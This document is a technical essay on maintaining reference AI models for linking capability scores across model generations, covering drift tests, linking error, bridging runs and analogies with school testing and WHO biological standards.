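The threshold that matters can change as models improve, even if the policy stays the same. TechSpot's *OpenAI welcomes the "AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cybersecurity. A ladder built around the lower "high" threshold would now need references on either side of "critical", and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are an obvious pair. A company may also reword its policy without moving the threshold. To check whether the threshold has moved, evaluators can apply the new wording to the existing references and see whether any ratings change.

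### A worked drift check

Suppose a reference solved 120 of 200 tasks (60%) when it joined the ladder but solves only 104 (52%) on a rerun. If we treat the runs as two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.60 × 0.40/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) = 0.049

The drop of 8 percentage points is 1.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 11% of the time, so this is weak evidence of drift.

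However, both runs used the same tasks, and a paired test makes use of that. McNemar's test looks only at tasks where the result changed. If b tasks went from solved to failed and c went from failed to solved, then:

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

Here b − c must be 16, but the answer also depends on how many results changed in total:

| Solved, then failed | Failed, then solved | z | Probability of a difference this large by chance |
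|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8 | 2.8 | 0.5% |
| 31 | 15 | 2.4 | 1.8% |
| 57 | 41 | 1.6 | 11% |

If all the tasks were equally hard for the model, we would expect about 98 results to change, as in the last row. Pairing would then add nothing, so the answer would be the same as before. If the tasks were spread over 8.3 logits, we would expect about 47 changes, close to the middle row. Only the first row meets the proposed 1% trigger. The trigger is strict because rerunning five references four times a year takes 20 tests. A 5% cutoff would produce about one false alarm a year, and a 1% cutoff about one every five years.

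The size of the shift matters too. A fall from 60% to 52% is 57 CAISI points if the tasks are equally hard, and about 119 if their difficulties are spread over 8.3 logits. With five references, the link error would be a fifth of that, or 11 to 24 points.

Before replacing the model, evaluators should rerun an open-weight reference on the same tasks. Its stored weights can't have changed, so if its score has also dropped, the problem is probably in the laboratory's setup or the tasks. If only the closed reference has dropped, they should check these things:

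- **The version.** Epoch AI found that some comparisons of Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 had used an early internal version, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April.
- **The budget.** The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's cyber time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when its budget went from two million to ten million tokens.
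- **Refusals, prompts, agent software and the grader.** Comparing the run records for tasks that changed from solved to failed should show which of these is responsible.

They should then rerun the reference with the original settings, and replace it only if the drop remains.

The standard error also has to be right. CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2 was 2.6 percentage points lower than the later score from UK AISI and CAISI. If both scores have the same standard error, that gap is two standard errors when every flag counts as independent, but only about 0.3 standard errors when each flaw counts once.

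Evaluators should compare results on the tasks themselves, because a model's score on a fitted scale can change even when there is no new data on that model. Epoch AI warns that this can happen when it refits its index. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's analysis but 169 by November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI had changed its method in the meantime, but that moved scores by only about one point on average.

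### How long a top reference lasts

From August 2025 to June 2026, seven models in turn topped Epoch's index after GPT-5, one every 44 days on average. Even if evaluators choose the strongest model available, a newer one will usually overtake it within about six weeks. The older model stays useful for longer because it still solves some of the tasks that suit slightly stronger models. A reasonable cutoff is when the best models are 241 points, or 1.39 logits, above it.

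CAISI's results give one estimate of how fast models improve. It scored DeepSeek V4 Pro 460 points below GPT-5.5 and found it about as capable as GPT-5. GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5, so the yearly gain is about 650 points, or 3.7 logits.

Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. ECI points don't convert exactly to logits, but four models have both ECI and CAISI scores, and a straight line fitted to them gives about 50 CAISI points per ECI point. The yearly gain is then about 690 CAISI points, or 4.0 logits. The two estimates agree partly because both rely on CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek.

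Progress may have sped up since then. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, 11.5 points above Claude Fable 5, which came out five months earlier.

| Basis for the pace | Logits a year | Until the best models are 241 points ahead | Until they are 482 points ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 months | 9 months |
| Epoch's trend since September 2024 | 4.0 | 4 months | 8 months |
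| Claude Fable 5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 7.8 | 2 months | 4 months |

The last row is the least reliable, because it depends on two models and on a conversion fitted to weaker ones. Bogaart and colleagues caution that Fable 5.2's score is only one data point. But a lifetime based on past progress can easily be too long. Before reasoning models, Epoch's index was rising by only 6 points a year, which would have given a top reference a lifetime of almost ten months. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. All these rates are for general capability, so a ladder for cyber or biology needs its own estimate.

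### A fixed calendar or a trigger

If references change on a fixed schedule, laboratories can budget for new ones and book time on closed models. A schedule is also harder to manipulate, because nobody can add or drop a reference just to change how one model looks. Triggers are easier to manipulate, since someone has to choose which tasks to measure and when. Writing down the trigger values and task sets in advance reduces this risk.

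Updating the reference set on a fixed schedule can be too slow when capability jumps. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A seven-month jump exceeds the four months of progress a top reference can absorb.

A larger jump may have followed in September. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the institute's hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than earlier ones and no planted route for an attacker. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it, but GPT-6 Astra, released about eight weeks later, solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did too, solving it in all 12 runs according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the top reference, the ladder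 would have had no reference in the informative range for that test.

Evaluators also can't rely on noticing that progress has sped up and then updating the reference set more often. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* took two to three months to reliably detect a doubling of the pace. At double the pace, a top reference would last only about two months.

Evaluators should therefore review the reference set every three months and make only urgent changes in between. At the current pace, the best models gain about 170 points in three months, which is within the 241-point limit, and about 340 in six, which exceeds it. Between reviews, evaluators should add a reference only if a new model is more than 241 points above the top reference or an existing reference is about to become unavailable. If a reference fails the drift check, they should stop using it for links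 until they find the cause.

### Adding at the top and keeping the bottom

Evaluators should add a new top reference before other models pass the old one. Otherwise they can only give each stronger model a lower bound or an extrapolation, and may have to presume that it has crossed the next threshold. Delay also makes it harder to connect the old and new references, because the old one falls further behind. On tasks that the best new model solves half the time, a top reference that started level with the best models would succeed about 27% of the time after three months, 12% after six and 5% after nine.

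Evaluators can't run future models in advance, so they should treat every record-setting model as a possible reference when they first test it, and run it with the frozen setup on every task set while they have access. They don't have to keep every one as a reference, because with neighbours 240 to 300 points apart, the ladder needs only two or three new top references a year.

Lower references should stay on the ladder because developers still release models at about that level. Nemotron 3 Ultra, released in June 2026, scored 143.1 on Epoch's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4 from May 2025. Claude Fable 5 came out five days after Nemotron and scored 19 points higher. If evaluators had dropped every reference from 2025, the ladder might have had no model close to Nemotron.

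Models well below the best can also be dangerous. According to Barry, GLM-5.3 is the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index but still trails the best closed ones. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that had not yet reached users.

As a proposed rule, evaluators should retire a lower reference only if no new model has scored within 241 points of it for a year and it isn't one of the references on either side of a threshold. Keeping it takes little work while its stored results are still valid. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* similarly used 70 of AISI's 96 narrow cyber tasks to compare new models with earlier ones. When AISI ran all 96 with a larger budget, the open models matched the same closed models.

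## Changing the reference set while keeping old results comparable

Before retiring a reference, evaluators should test the old and new references together, then publish a conversion between the old and new scales, along with the conversion's error. In the example below, one change to the reference set adds a standard error of about 26 CAISI points to any comparison between results from before and after it, and four changes in a row can double that error. Keeping some of the original references limits how much the error grows. School testing and medicine have dealt with the same problem for decades, but AI models change more between generations than pupils or reagents do.

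### The procedure

1. Store the old references with their exact settings, along with the result and raw output of every attempt at every task.
2. Carry out a bridging run, in which the old and new references attempt both the old and the new tasks.
3. Estimate the shift between the two scales.
4. Check that the shift is about the same for every shared model.
5. Publish the conversion, its error and each shared model's own shift.
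6. Give the new scale a version number, and quote it with every score.

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) carried out a bridging run in 2004 for its long-term reading and mathematics tests, which contained outdated material and made no special arrangements for pupils with disabilities or limited English. The *2004 Bridge Study*, from the US National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), explains that NAEP randomly assigned pupils either to a revised test or to a copy of the 1999 test, given under the 1999 procedures. NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress* reports about 14,000 pupils per subject for the old version, 24,000 for the revised reading test and 22,000 for the revised mathematics test.

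Random assignment meant that any difference in results had to come from the changes to the test or its rules. NCES attributed the differences entirely to pupils whom the old rules would have excluded, and concluded that the trend line could continue. NAEP's website, The Nation's Report Card, describes the link as "powerful and valid", while a paper from NAGB, the board that governs NAEP, describes the trend lines as "disrupted" in 2004. Both descriptions are fair, because the study linked the two tests but couldn't undo the change in who took them. A ladder has the same limitation if evaluators change the token budget or agent software at the same time as the references. They should change the setup separately, or run the shared models under both setups.

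AI evaluators can use a simpler design than NAEP's by giving both tests to a single group of models. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists this among several ways to collect data for linking scores. It suits frozen models because they don't tire or learn from the first test, but a ladder has only about five models, whereas NAEP had thousands of pupils.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has already withdrawn one of five references. Evaluators want to add a stronger model at the top and replace 285 old tasks with 285 new ones. The bridging run has four parts:

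| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Four old references | Rerun to check that the stored results still hold (1,140 attempts) | Show how hard the new tasks are on the old scale (1,140 attempts) |
| New reference | Places it among the old references (285 attempts) | Tests whether both task sets put it in the same place (285 attempts) |

The 2,850 attempts cost $28,500 at the $10 per attempt assumed earlier. Skipping the rerun would save $11,400, but then evaluators could mistake drift in a closed model for a difference between the task sets.

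Next, they fit the results on the new tasks separately, which gives a second scale with its own zero. These are the invented positions of the four shared models, in logits:

| Shared model | Old scale | New scale | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | −0.38 | 1.88 |
| B | 3.00 | 0.59 | 2.41 |
| C | 4.70 | 3.00 | 1.70 |
| D | 6.40 | 4.39 | 2.01 |

The average shift is 2.00, so adding 2.00 to a new position converts it to the old scale. A single number is enough because, in the one-parameter model, changing the test-takers shifts every task's difficulty by the same constant. Wang and colleagues note that this property, which Rasch called specific objectivity, holds only across suitable sets of test-takers.

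The four shifts have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, so the linking error is 0.3/√4 = 0.15 logits, or about 26 CAISI points. If 0.3 is the usual spread, known from many earlier links, the 95% margin is about ±51 points. If evaluators have only these four shifts to estimate the spread from, the margin grows to about ±83. (The earlier comparison of three, five and seven references assumed a scatter of 0.3 logits in each position, which makes the shifts vary by 0.42.)

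The new reference is at 5.90 on the new scale, which converts to 7.90 on the old scale. If its results on the old tasks put it at 7.75, the gap of 0.15 is well within the error, so the two task sets give consistent estimates.

The individual shifts also need checking for a trend, because a steady rise or fall from the weakest model to the strongest would mean the two scales have different units. Here the trend is −0.02 logits per logit, with a standard error of 0.10. That is no sign of different units, but four models are too few to rule out a 10% difference.

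One reference model's shift might also differ greatly from the others. PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, has a similar problem when a question is unusually hard in one country, perhaps because of its translation. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) describes the usual solution, which is to keep the question but estimate a separate difficulty for that country and language. PISA drops a question for a group only when the mismatch is very large or a separate estimate doesn't solve the problem. Evaluators could similarly give the unusual model its own position on the new scale and leave it out of the average shift.

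Evaluators should decide the rule for excluding a model before the run. In the example, dropping B would lower the shift to 1.86 and dropping C would raise it to 2.10, so someone who chose between them after seeing the results could change the outcome by 41 CAISI points. One possible rule is to exclude a model only if its shift is more than 0.9 logits, or three times the usual spread, from the median of the others. Evaluators should then publish the result both with and without the excluded model.

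### Using the conversion

Suppose an earlier model scored 6.10 on the old scale and a new model scores 4.50 on the new one, each with a standard error of 0.12. The new model's score converts to 6.50 on the old scale, a lead of 0.40 logits. If we ignore the linking error, the standard error of that lead is √(0.12² + 0.12²) = 0.17, and the lead looks statistically significant at 2.4 standard errors. Including the linking error of 0.15 raises the standard error to √(0.12² + 0.12² + 0.15²) = 0.23, which reduces the lead to 1.8 standard errors.

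*Estimating Linking Error in PIRLS* points out that, in an international reading test, linking error affects comparisons between rounds of testing but not within a round. For an important comparison, evaluators can therefore avoid this error by running the older model on the new tasks too, if they still have access to it.

Readers can tell from the version number whether existing scores have changed, if evaluators number versions consistently. A sensible convention is to go from 1.0 to 1.1 when they add references or tasks without changing any existing score, and from 1 to 2 when existing scores change. A developer that wrote a threshold into its policy as "5.2 on version 1" would then know when it had to convert the number.

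### How errors build up

If the errors of successive changes are independent, their squares add. Four changes with an error of 0.15 logits each give a combined error of √4 × 0.15 = 0.30 logits, or about 52 CAISI points, with a 95% margin of ±102 points.

That matters little for measuring long-term progress, since 52 points is about a month of progress at the current pace. But it matters a lot near a threshold, because a model that appears to be 80 points below a threshold set four versions ago might be above it.

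Errors in the same direction add up faster. For example, each new task set might rely more on tools that developers have trained only recent models to use. The old references would then do worse than their general capability implies, so the new tasks would look too hard and new models too strong. Four such errors of 0.15 logits add up to 0.60 logits, or 104 points.

But when the same models take part in successive links, part of the error cancels. Suppose a reference model scores 0.2 logits too high on the second task set by chance. This distorts the link between the first and second sets in one direction and the link between the second and third by the same amount in the other, so the two errors cancel. This works only if evaluators use the same stored results for the second set in both links.

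These figures assume that every change replaces the whole task set and that a model's shift between any two sets varies by 0.3 logits. They are standard errors in CAISI points:

| Models that connect the scales | After 1 change | After 4 changes | After 8 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four different models at each change | 26 | 52 | 74 |
| A five-model ladder that replaces one reference at each change | 26 | 34 | 43 |
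| One original reference, kept throughout and used alone | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| Four original references, kept throughout | 26 | 26 | 26 |

Linking each new version directly to the original four references therefore stops the error from building up. Keeping only one of them caps the error at 52 points, which is better than a chain of entirely different models only after more than four changes. A single reference also leaves nothing to check it against. The international school tests TIMSS (mathematics and science) and PIRLS (reading) keep a larger share, with each round designed to have 60% of its questions in common with the next. Keeping three of five references would match that share and give a direct link with an error of 30 points.

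A reference model kept from the old set has to be able to solve some of the new tasks. At the current pace of progress, a model that was among the best a year ago would solve only about 2% of the tasks that today's best models solve half the time, so evaluators need to include easier tasks in every new set. With 50 tasks that the old model solves about half the time, chance alone would leave a standard error of 0.28 logits. With 200 such tasks, the error would fall to 0.14.

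Medicine has a similar problem because laboratories use up their reference substances. The World Health Organization (WHO) supplies ampoules of standard preparations of substances such as clotting agents. Many have a value in International Units, a measure of biological activity, and the contents of the ampoule define the unit. NIBSC, a British institute that prepares such standards, explains that when stocks run low, several laboratories compare a candidate replacement directly with the existing standard. They assign its value so that the activity of one unit stays as close as possible to what it was, even if the new ampoule contains a different number of units.

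Each replacement takes its value from its predecessor, so errors can build up with each replacement, as they do with each rung of a ladder. Calibrating a replacement against several existing standards can limit this. When WHO had almost run out of its human standard for thromboplastin, a reagent for blood-clotting tests, Chantarangkul, Negri and colleagues (1998) tested two candidate replacements in 19 laboratories. They calibrated both against three existing standards, of human, rabbit and bovine origin, to reduce differences between the routes of calibration.

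Evaluators could copy several parts of that study. They could start while the old reference is still available, test two candidates in case one proves unsuitable, and have more than one laboratory do the bridging run, so that a fault in one laboratory's setup doesn't become part of the scale.

They would also need someone with the authority to approve the result. WHO's *Providing International biological reference standards* describes how, in medicine, the study leads to a recommendation from an expert committee. WHO's *Recommendations for the preparation, characterization, establishment and use* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2004, gives the detailed procedure. AI evaluation has no equivalent committee, and a developer shouldn't approve a conversion that affects whether its own model counts as having crossed a threshold.

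### Holding old values fixed or re-estimating everything

The worked example keeps the old scale fixed and places the new results on it. The alternative is to fit all the old and new results together and re-estimate every position.

Suppose the first version placed one of five references 0.2 logits too high. If evaluators hold its position fixed, every later task set looks about 0.04 logits too hard, and every later model looks too strong by the same amount, or about 7 CAISI points. If they re-estimate everything, new results gradually correct the mistake, but published scores also change, even for models that nobody has retested. A developer could learn that its model had crossed a threshold because evaluators tested a different model.

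PISA has used both approaches. In 2015, the OECD refitted the data from all rounds up to that year in a series of joint fits, then worked out how to convert the new scales to the one it used for published scores. For the 2018 and 2022 rounds, it kept the difficulties of reused questions at their earlier values and estimated only those of new questions, except where a reused question no longer fitted a particular group.

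The OECD also kept its past results as published when it changed its methods in the 2015 round. It moved most testing to computers and stopped counting unanswered questions at the end of a test as wrong. It adds the uncertainty from these changes when it tests whether a country's trend is significant.

To estimate that uncertainty, the OECD compares each country's average under two calibrations of the same round. With G countries, the basic formula is:

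linking error = √((1/G) × Σ(average under first calibration − average under second calibration)²)

In practice, it uses a median-based version so that a few unusual countries don't dominate. Evaluators can apply the basic formula to reference models. If five references move by +10, −20, +5, −15 and +20 points when new data are added to the fit, the squared changes average 230, and the linking error is the square root of that, about 15 points.

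This measures how much the scale depends on which data went into the fit, and it doesn't replace the calculation from individual shifts. PISA changed how it calculates linking error in 2015, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2022), in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA*, found that the old and new methods capture different kinds of uncertainty. The old one measured how far a trend depends on the choice of questions. For a ladder, the spread of the shared models' shifts measures the equivalent dependence on the choice of shared models. Evaluators should therefore publish both the error from refitting and the error from individual shifts.

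Habba, Itzhak and colleagues tested both approaches on AI benchmarks in *Growing Pains* (2026). They used results from 395 models on six benchmarks, and from 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. They added one dataset at a time, in random order, and after each step predicted models' full scores from a small selection of questions. In one version they held the properties of earlier questions fixed, and in the other they re-estimated everything.

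The fixed version predicted full scores to within 2–3 percentage points using 100 questions per dataset, and the error didn't grow noticeably as the chain got longer. Re-estimating everything was no more accurate. On the six benchmarks, both methods' rankings had a 0.97 correlation with the full results using 200 questions per dataset. Re-estimating took more work with each added dataset, while the fixed version took the same amount each time.

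This is good evidence that holding old values fixed doesn't have to cause large errors, but Habba and colleagues didn't test the hardest part of maintaining a ladder, which is replacing reference models that developers have withdrawn. They fixed the properties of questions, which they could keep indefinitely, and added datasets. They also needed many reference models. On the six benchmarks, results were unstable with 25 reference models and became reliable at about 100, although 25 were enough on MMLU. Their statistical model estimates several numbers for each question, so the one-parameter model should need fewer reference models, but probably still more than five.

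Some software for holding values fixed also assumes that new test-takers resemble the old ones in ability. The manual page for one such routine, reproduced in Quantargo's *fixedCalib*, recommends it only when the two groups have a similar spread of ability. That is roughly true of successive groups of 15-year-olds but not of successive groups of AI models. A routine that assumed new models were no stronger than old ones could underestimate how hard the tasks are when the new models are more capable. Evaluators should fix the positions of the shared references and estimate each new model separately, without assuming anything about new models as a group.

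### How Epoch AI and CAISI keep their scales going

Epoch AI re-estimates its whole index when it adds data. Its rough plan at launch was to try to keep its two fixed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, at those values as it added benchmarks, but it also says it may revisit the values as new models and benchmarks come in.

There will be good reasons to revisit the ECI's two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The distance between them sets the size of an ECI point, and benchmarks that are too hard for both provide almost no information about that distance. OpenAI is also about to shut down GPT-5, which will make it difficult to test on new benchmarks. Scores for the latest models will increasingly depend on a distance that can be estimated only from old data.

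Evaluators can change the two models that set the scale with simple arithmetic if they change nothing else at the same time. Suppose Epoch AI moved GPT-5 from 150 to 100 and Claude Fable 5 from 162.5 to 150. The 12.5 points between them would become 50, so every new score would be four times the old one minus 500. GPT-5.5 would go from 158.7 to 134.8. This conversion is exact as long as both sets of scores come from the same fit. If Epoch AI also added new benchmarks, the new data would change some scores too, and no single formula could convert them all. It would be better to publish one fit on both scales before adding the new data.

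CAISI connects old and new models by keeping older benchmarks in its calculations. In its July assessment of GLM-5.2, the overall scale used 15 benchmarks, nine current and six that CAISI calls historical: Cybench and CVE-Bench for cyber, Breakpoint for software, and Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU Pro and MMMLU for science and knowledge. An old model tested only on Cybench and a new one tested only on CTF-Archive can be placed on the same scale if enough other models were tested on both.

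The connection depends on those other models, but readers can't see how many there are because CAISI's table of results covers only the nine current benchmarks. Running the newest models on the historical benchmarks would add little if they solved nearly everything. Old public tasks may also have leaked into the training data of newer models. The OECD requires that questions shared between rounds keep their measurement properties over time, and a leaked task doesn't meet that requirement. A frozen reference model can't learn the answers later, so shared models are a safer long-term connection than shared tasks.

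CAISI's scale can also change from one report to the next. The May fit used 16 benchmarks and the July fit used 15, so their scores need a conversion before they can be compared.

For a ladder tied to safety thresholds, holding old values fixed is the better default because developers and regulators need published scores not to change. Evaluators should also re-estimate all values once a year, without publishing the results as official scores. They can keep the fixed scale if every shared reference moves by less than 50 points, the tolerance proposed earlier for a new laboratory. Otherwise, they should issue a new major version with a conversion from the old one.

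### A reference that moves by design

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry association MLCommons, uses a reference that its designers expect to change. The benchmark measures how often a chatbot gives an unsafe response to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define a system's score S as the percentage of its responses that are unsafe, and compare it with the reference's score:

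S* = S(system)/S(reference)

To find the reference, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring systems that have fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and uses the worse of their two scores. It does this separately for each hazard and for the overall grade. The last two columns below show what the grades mean when the reference gives unsafe responses 2% of the time and when it has improved to 0.6%:

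| Grade | Rule | Unsafe responses, reference at 2% | Unsafe responses, reference at 0.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | S(system) at most 0.1% | Up to 0.1% | Up to 0.1% |
| Very Good | S* at most 0.5 | Up to 1% | Up to 0.3% |
| Good | S* between 0.5 and 1.5 | 1–3% | 0.3–0.9% |
| Fair | S* from 1.5 to just under 3 | 3–6% | 0.9–1.8% |
| Poor | S* of 3 or more | 6% or more | 1.8% or more |

A system with 2% unsafe responses would fall from Good to Poor without changing at all. Only Excellent has a fixed meaning.

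MLCommons sensibly chose this design so that grades reflect what developers can achieve with current technology. The rule guarantees that at least two small open systems earn Good or better, and developers have to keep improving as the reference improves. The ratio also partly cancels grading errors, because AILuminate's automatic grader wrongly marks many safe responses from both the tested system and the reference as unsafe.

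A moving reference suits a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is about as safe as current technology allows, but it would be a poor basis for a threshold on dangerous capability. A rule that models be no more capable at cyberattack than the best open model would permit more dangerous models every year. Evaluators who want to serve both purposes can publish a fixed score alongside the comparison with current models. MLCommons would only need to publish the reference's violation rate with each AILuminate grade for readers to be able to convert old grades into approximate rates.

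### Where the analogy with pupils and reagents fails

Results from school tests and biological standards stay comparable over time because each generation of students or reagents is similar enough to the last. Fifteen-year-olds in 2022 learned to read in much the same way as those in 2018, and a replacement reagent is supposed to work the same way in a blood test as the old one. But a new AI model may have been trained by a different method from its predecessors and may be able to use tools that they can't.

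Suppose the shift between the old and new tasks is 1.6 logits for two older references and 2.4 for two newer ones. The average is still 2.0, but it is wrong by 0.4 logits, or about 70 CAISI points, for each model. The four models, as a group, no longer meet Rasch's condition, so no single conversion is correct for all of them.

Evaluators should then look for the tasks that cause the difference. If the older references fail only because they handle one tool badly, leaving those tasks out of the link may make the shifts agree. If the difference appears across the whole task set, evaluators could link through the newer pair alone and warn readers not to compare older models across the change. With two models and the usual spread of 0.3 logits, that link would have an error of 0.21 logits, or 37 points.

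In 2022, PISA used a more thorough check. It modeled the old and new mathematics questions as measuring two separate abilities, to see whether the new questions measured something different. Country averages on the two abilities correlated at 0.91 to 0.99, and the OECD kept a single scale. Five reference models are far too few for this analysis, but evaluators could try it with a larger set, such as the 35 models in CAISI's fit.

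Linking every version directly to the original references accumulates less error than a chain of smaller steps, but it compares the models that are least alike. Evaluators should also calculate the chained result, because each step in the chain compares neighbouring generations. After four changes, a chain of different models and a direct link through one original reference each have an error of about 0.30 logits. If the errors are independent and the two results differ by more than about 0.8 logits, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the scale has probably stopped measuring the same thing.

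### When the last copy is gone

A reference model may become unavailable before anyone has run it on the new tasks. If evaluators still have the old tasks and the stored results, they can run new reference models on the old tasks and place them on the old scale, because the lost model's results already helped determine how hard those tasks are.

The best replacement for a retired reference model is one about as capable, because a much stronger model would solve nearly all the old tasks, making its capability hard to estimate from them. Such replacements are often available. For example, Nemotron 3 Ultra scores close to the retired Claude Opus 4 on Epoch's index.

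If the old tasks have leaked, new models may have trained on the answers, so evaluators should instead look for models released before the leak that they can still run on both task sets. These models need not have been on the ladder, as long as evaluators can run them with the original settings. Evaluators can also ask the developer to run the missing reference one last time. This is more likely to work if the developer has promised to keep the model's weights.

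If none of this works, no statistical method can link the two scales, because without a shared model or task, any shift between them fits the results equally well. Evaluators could still compare the scales roughly by using human working time. If tasks that take an expert eight hours are at 5.0 on the old scale and 3.2 on the new one, the shift is about 1.8 logits. But human times could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, as in the check of METR's data. If each doubling of human time makes a task one logit harder, that is an error of 1.2 logits, or about 209 CAISI points.

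Evaluators shouldn't use a link that poor to decide whether a model is safe to release. They should end the old trend line in their charts, start a new scale, and set its thresholds by testing what models on it can do, with human trials where necessary. In the meantime, developers should keep the safeguards on any model that crossed a threshold on the old scale, and treat a new model that matches it on the same tests as having crossed that threshold too.
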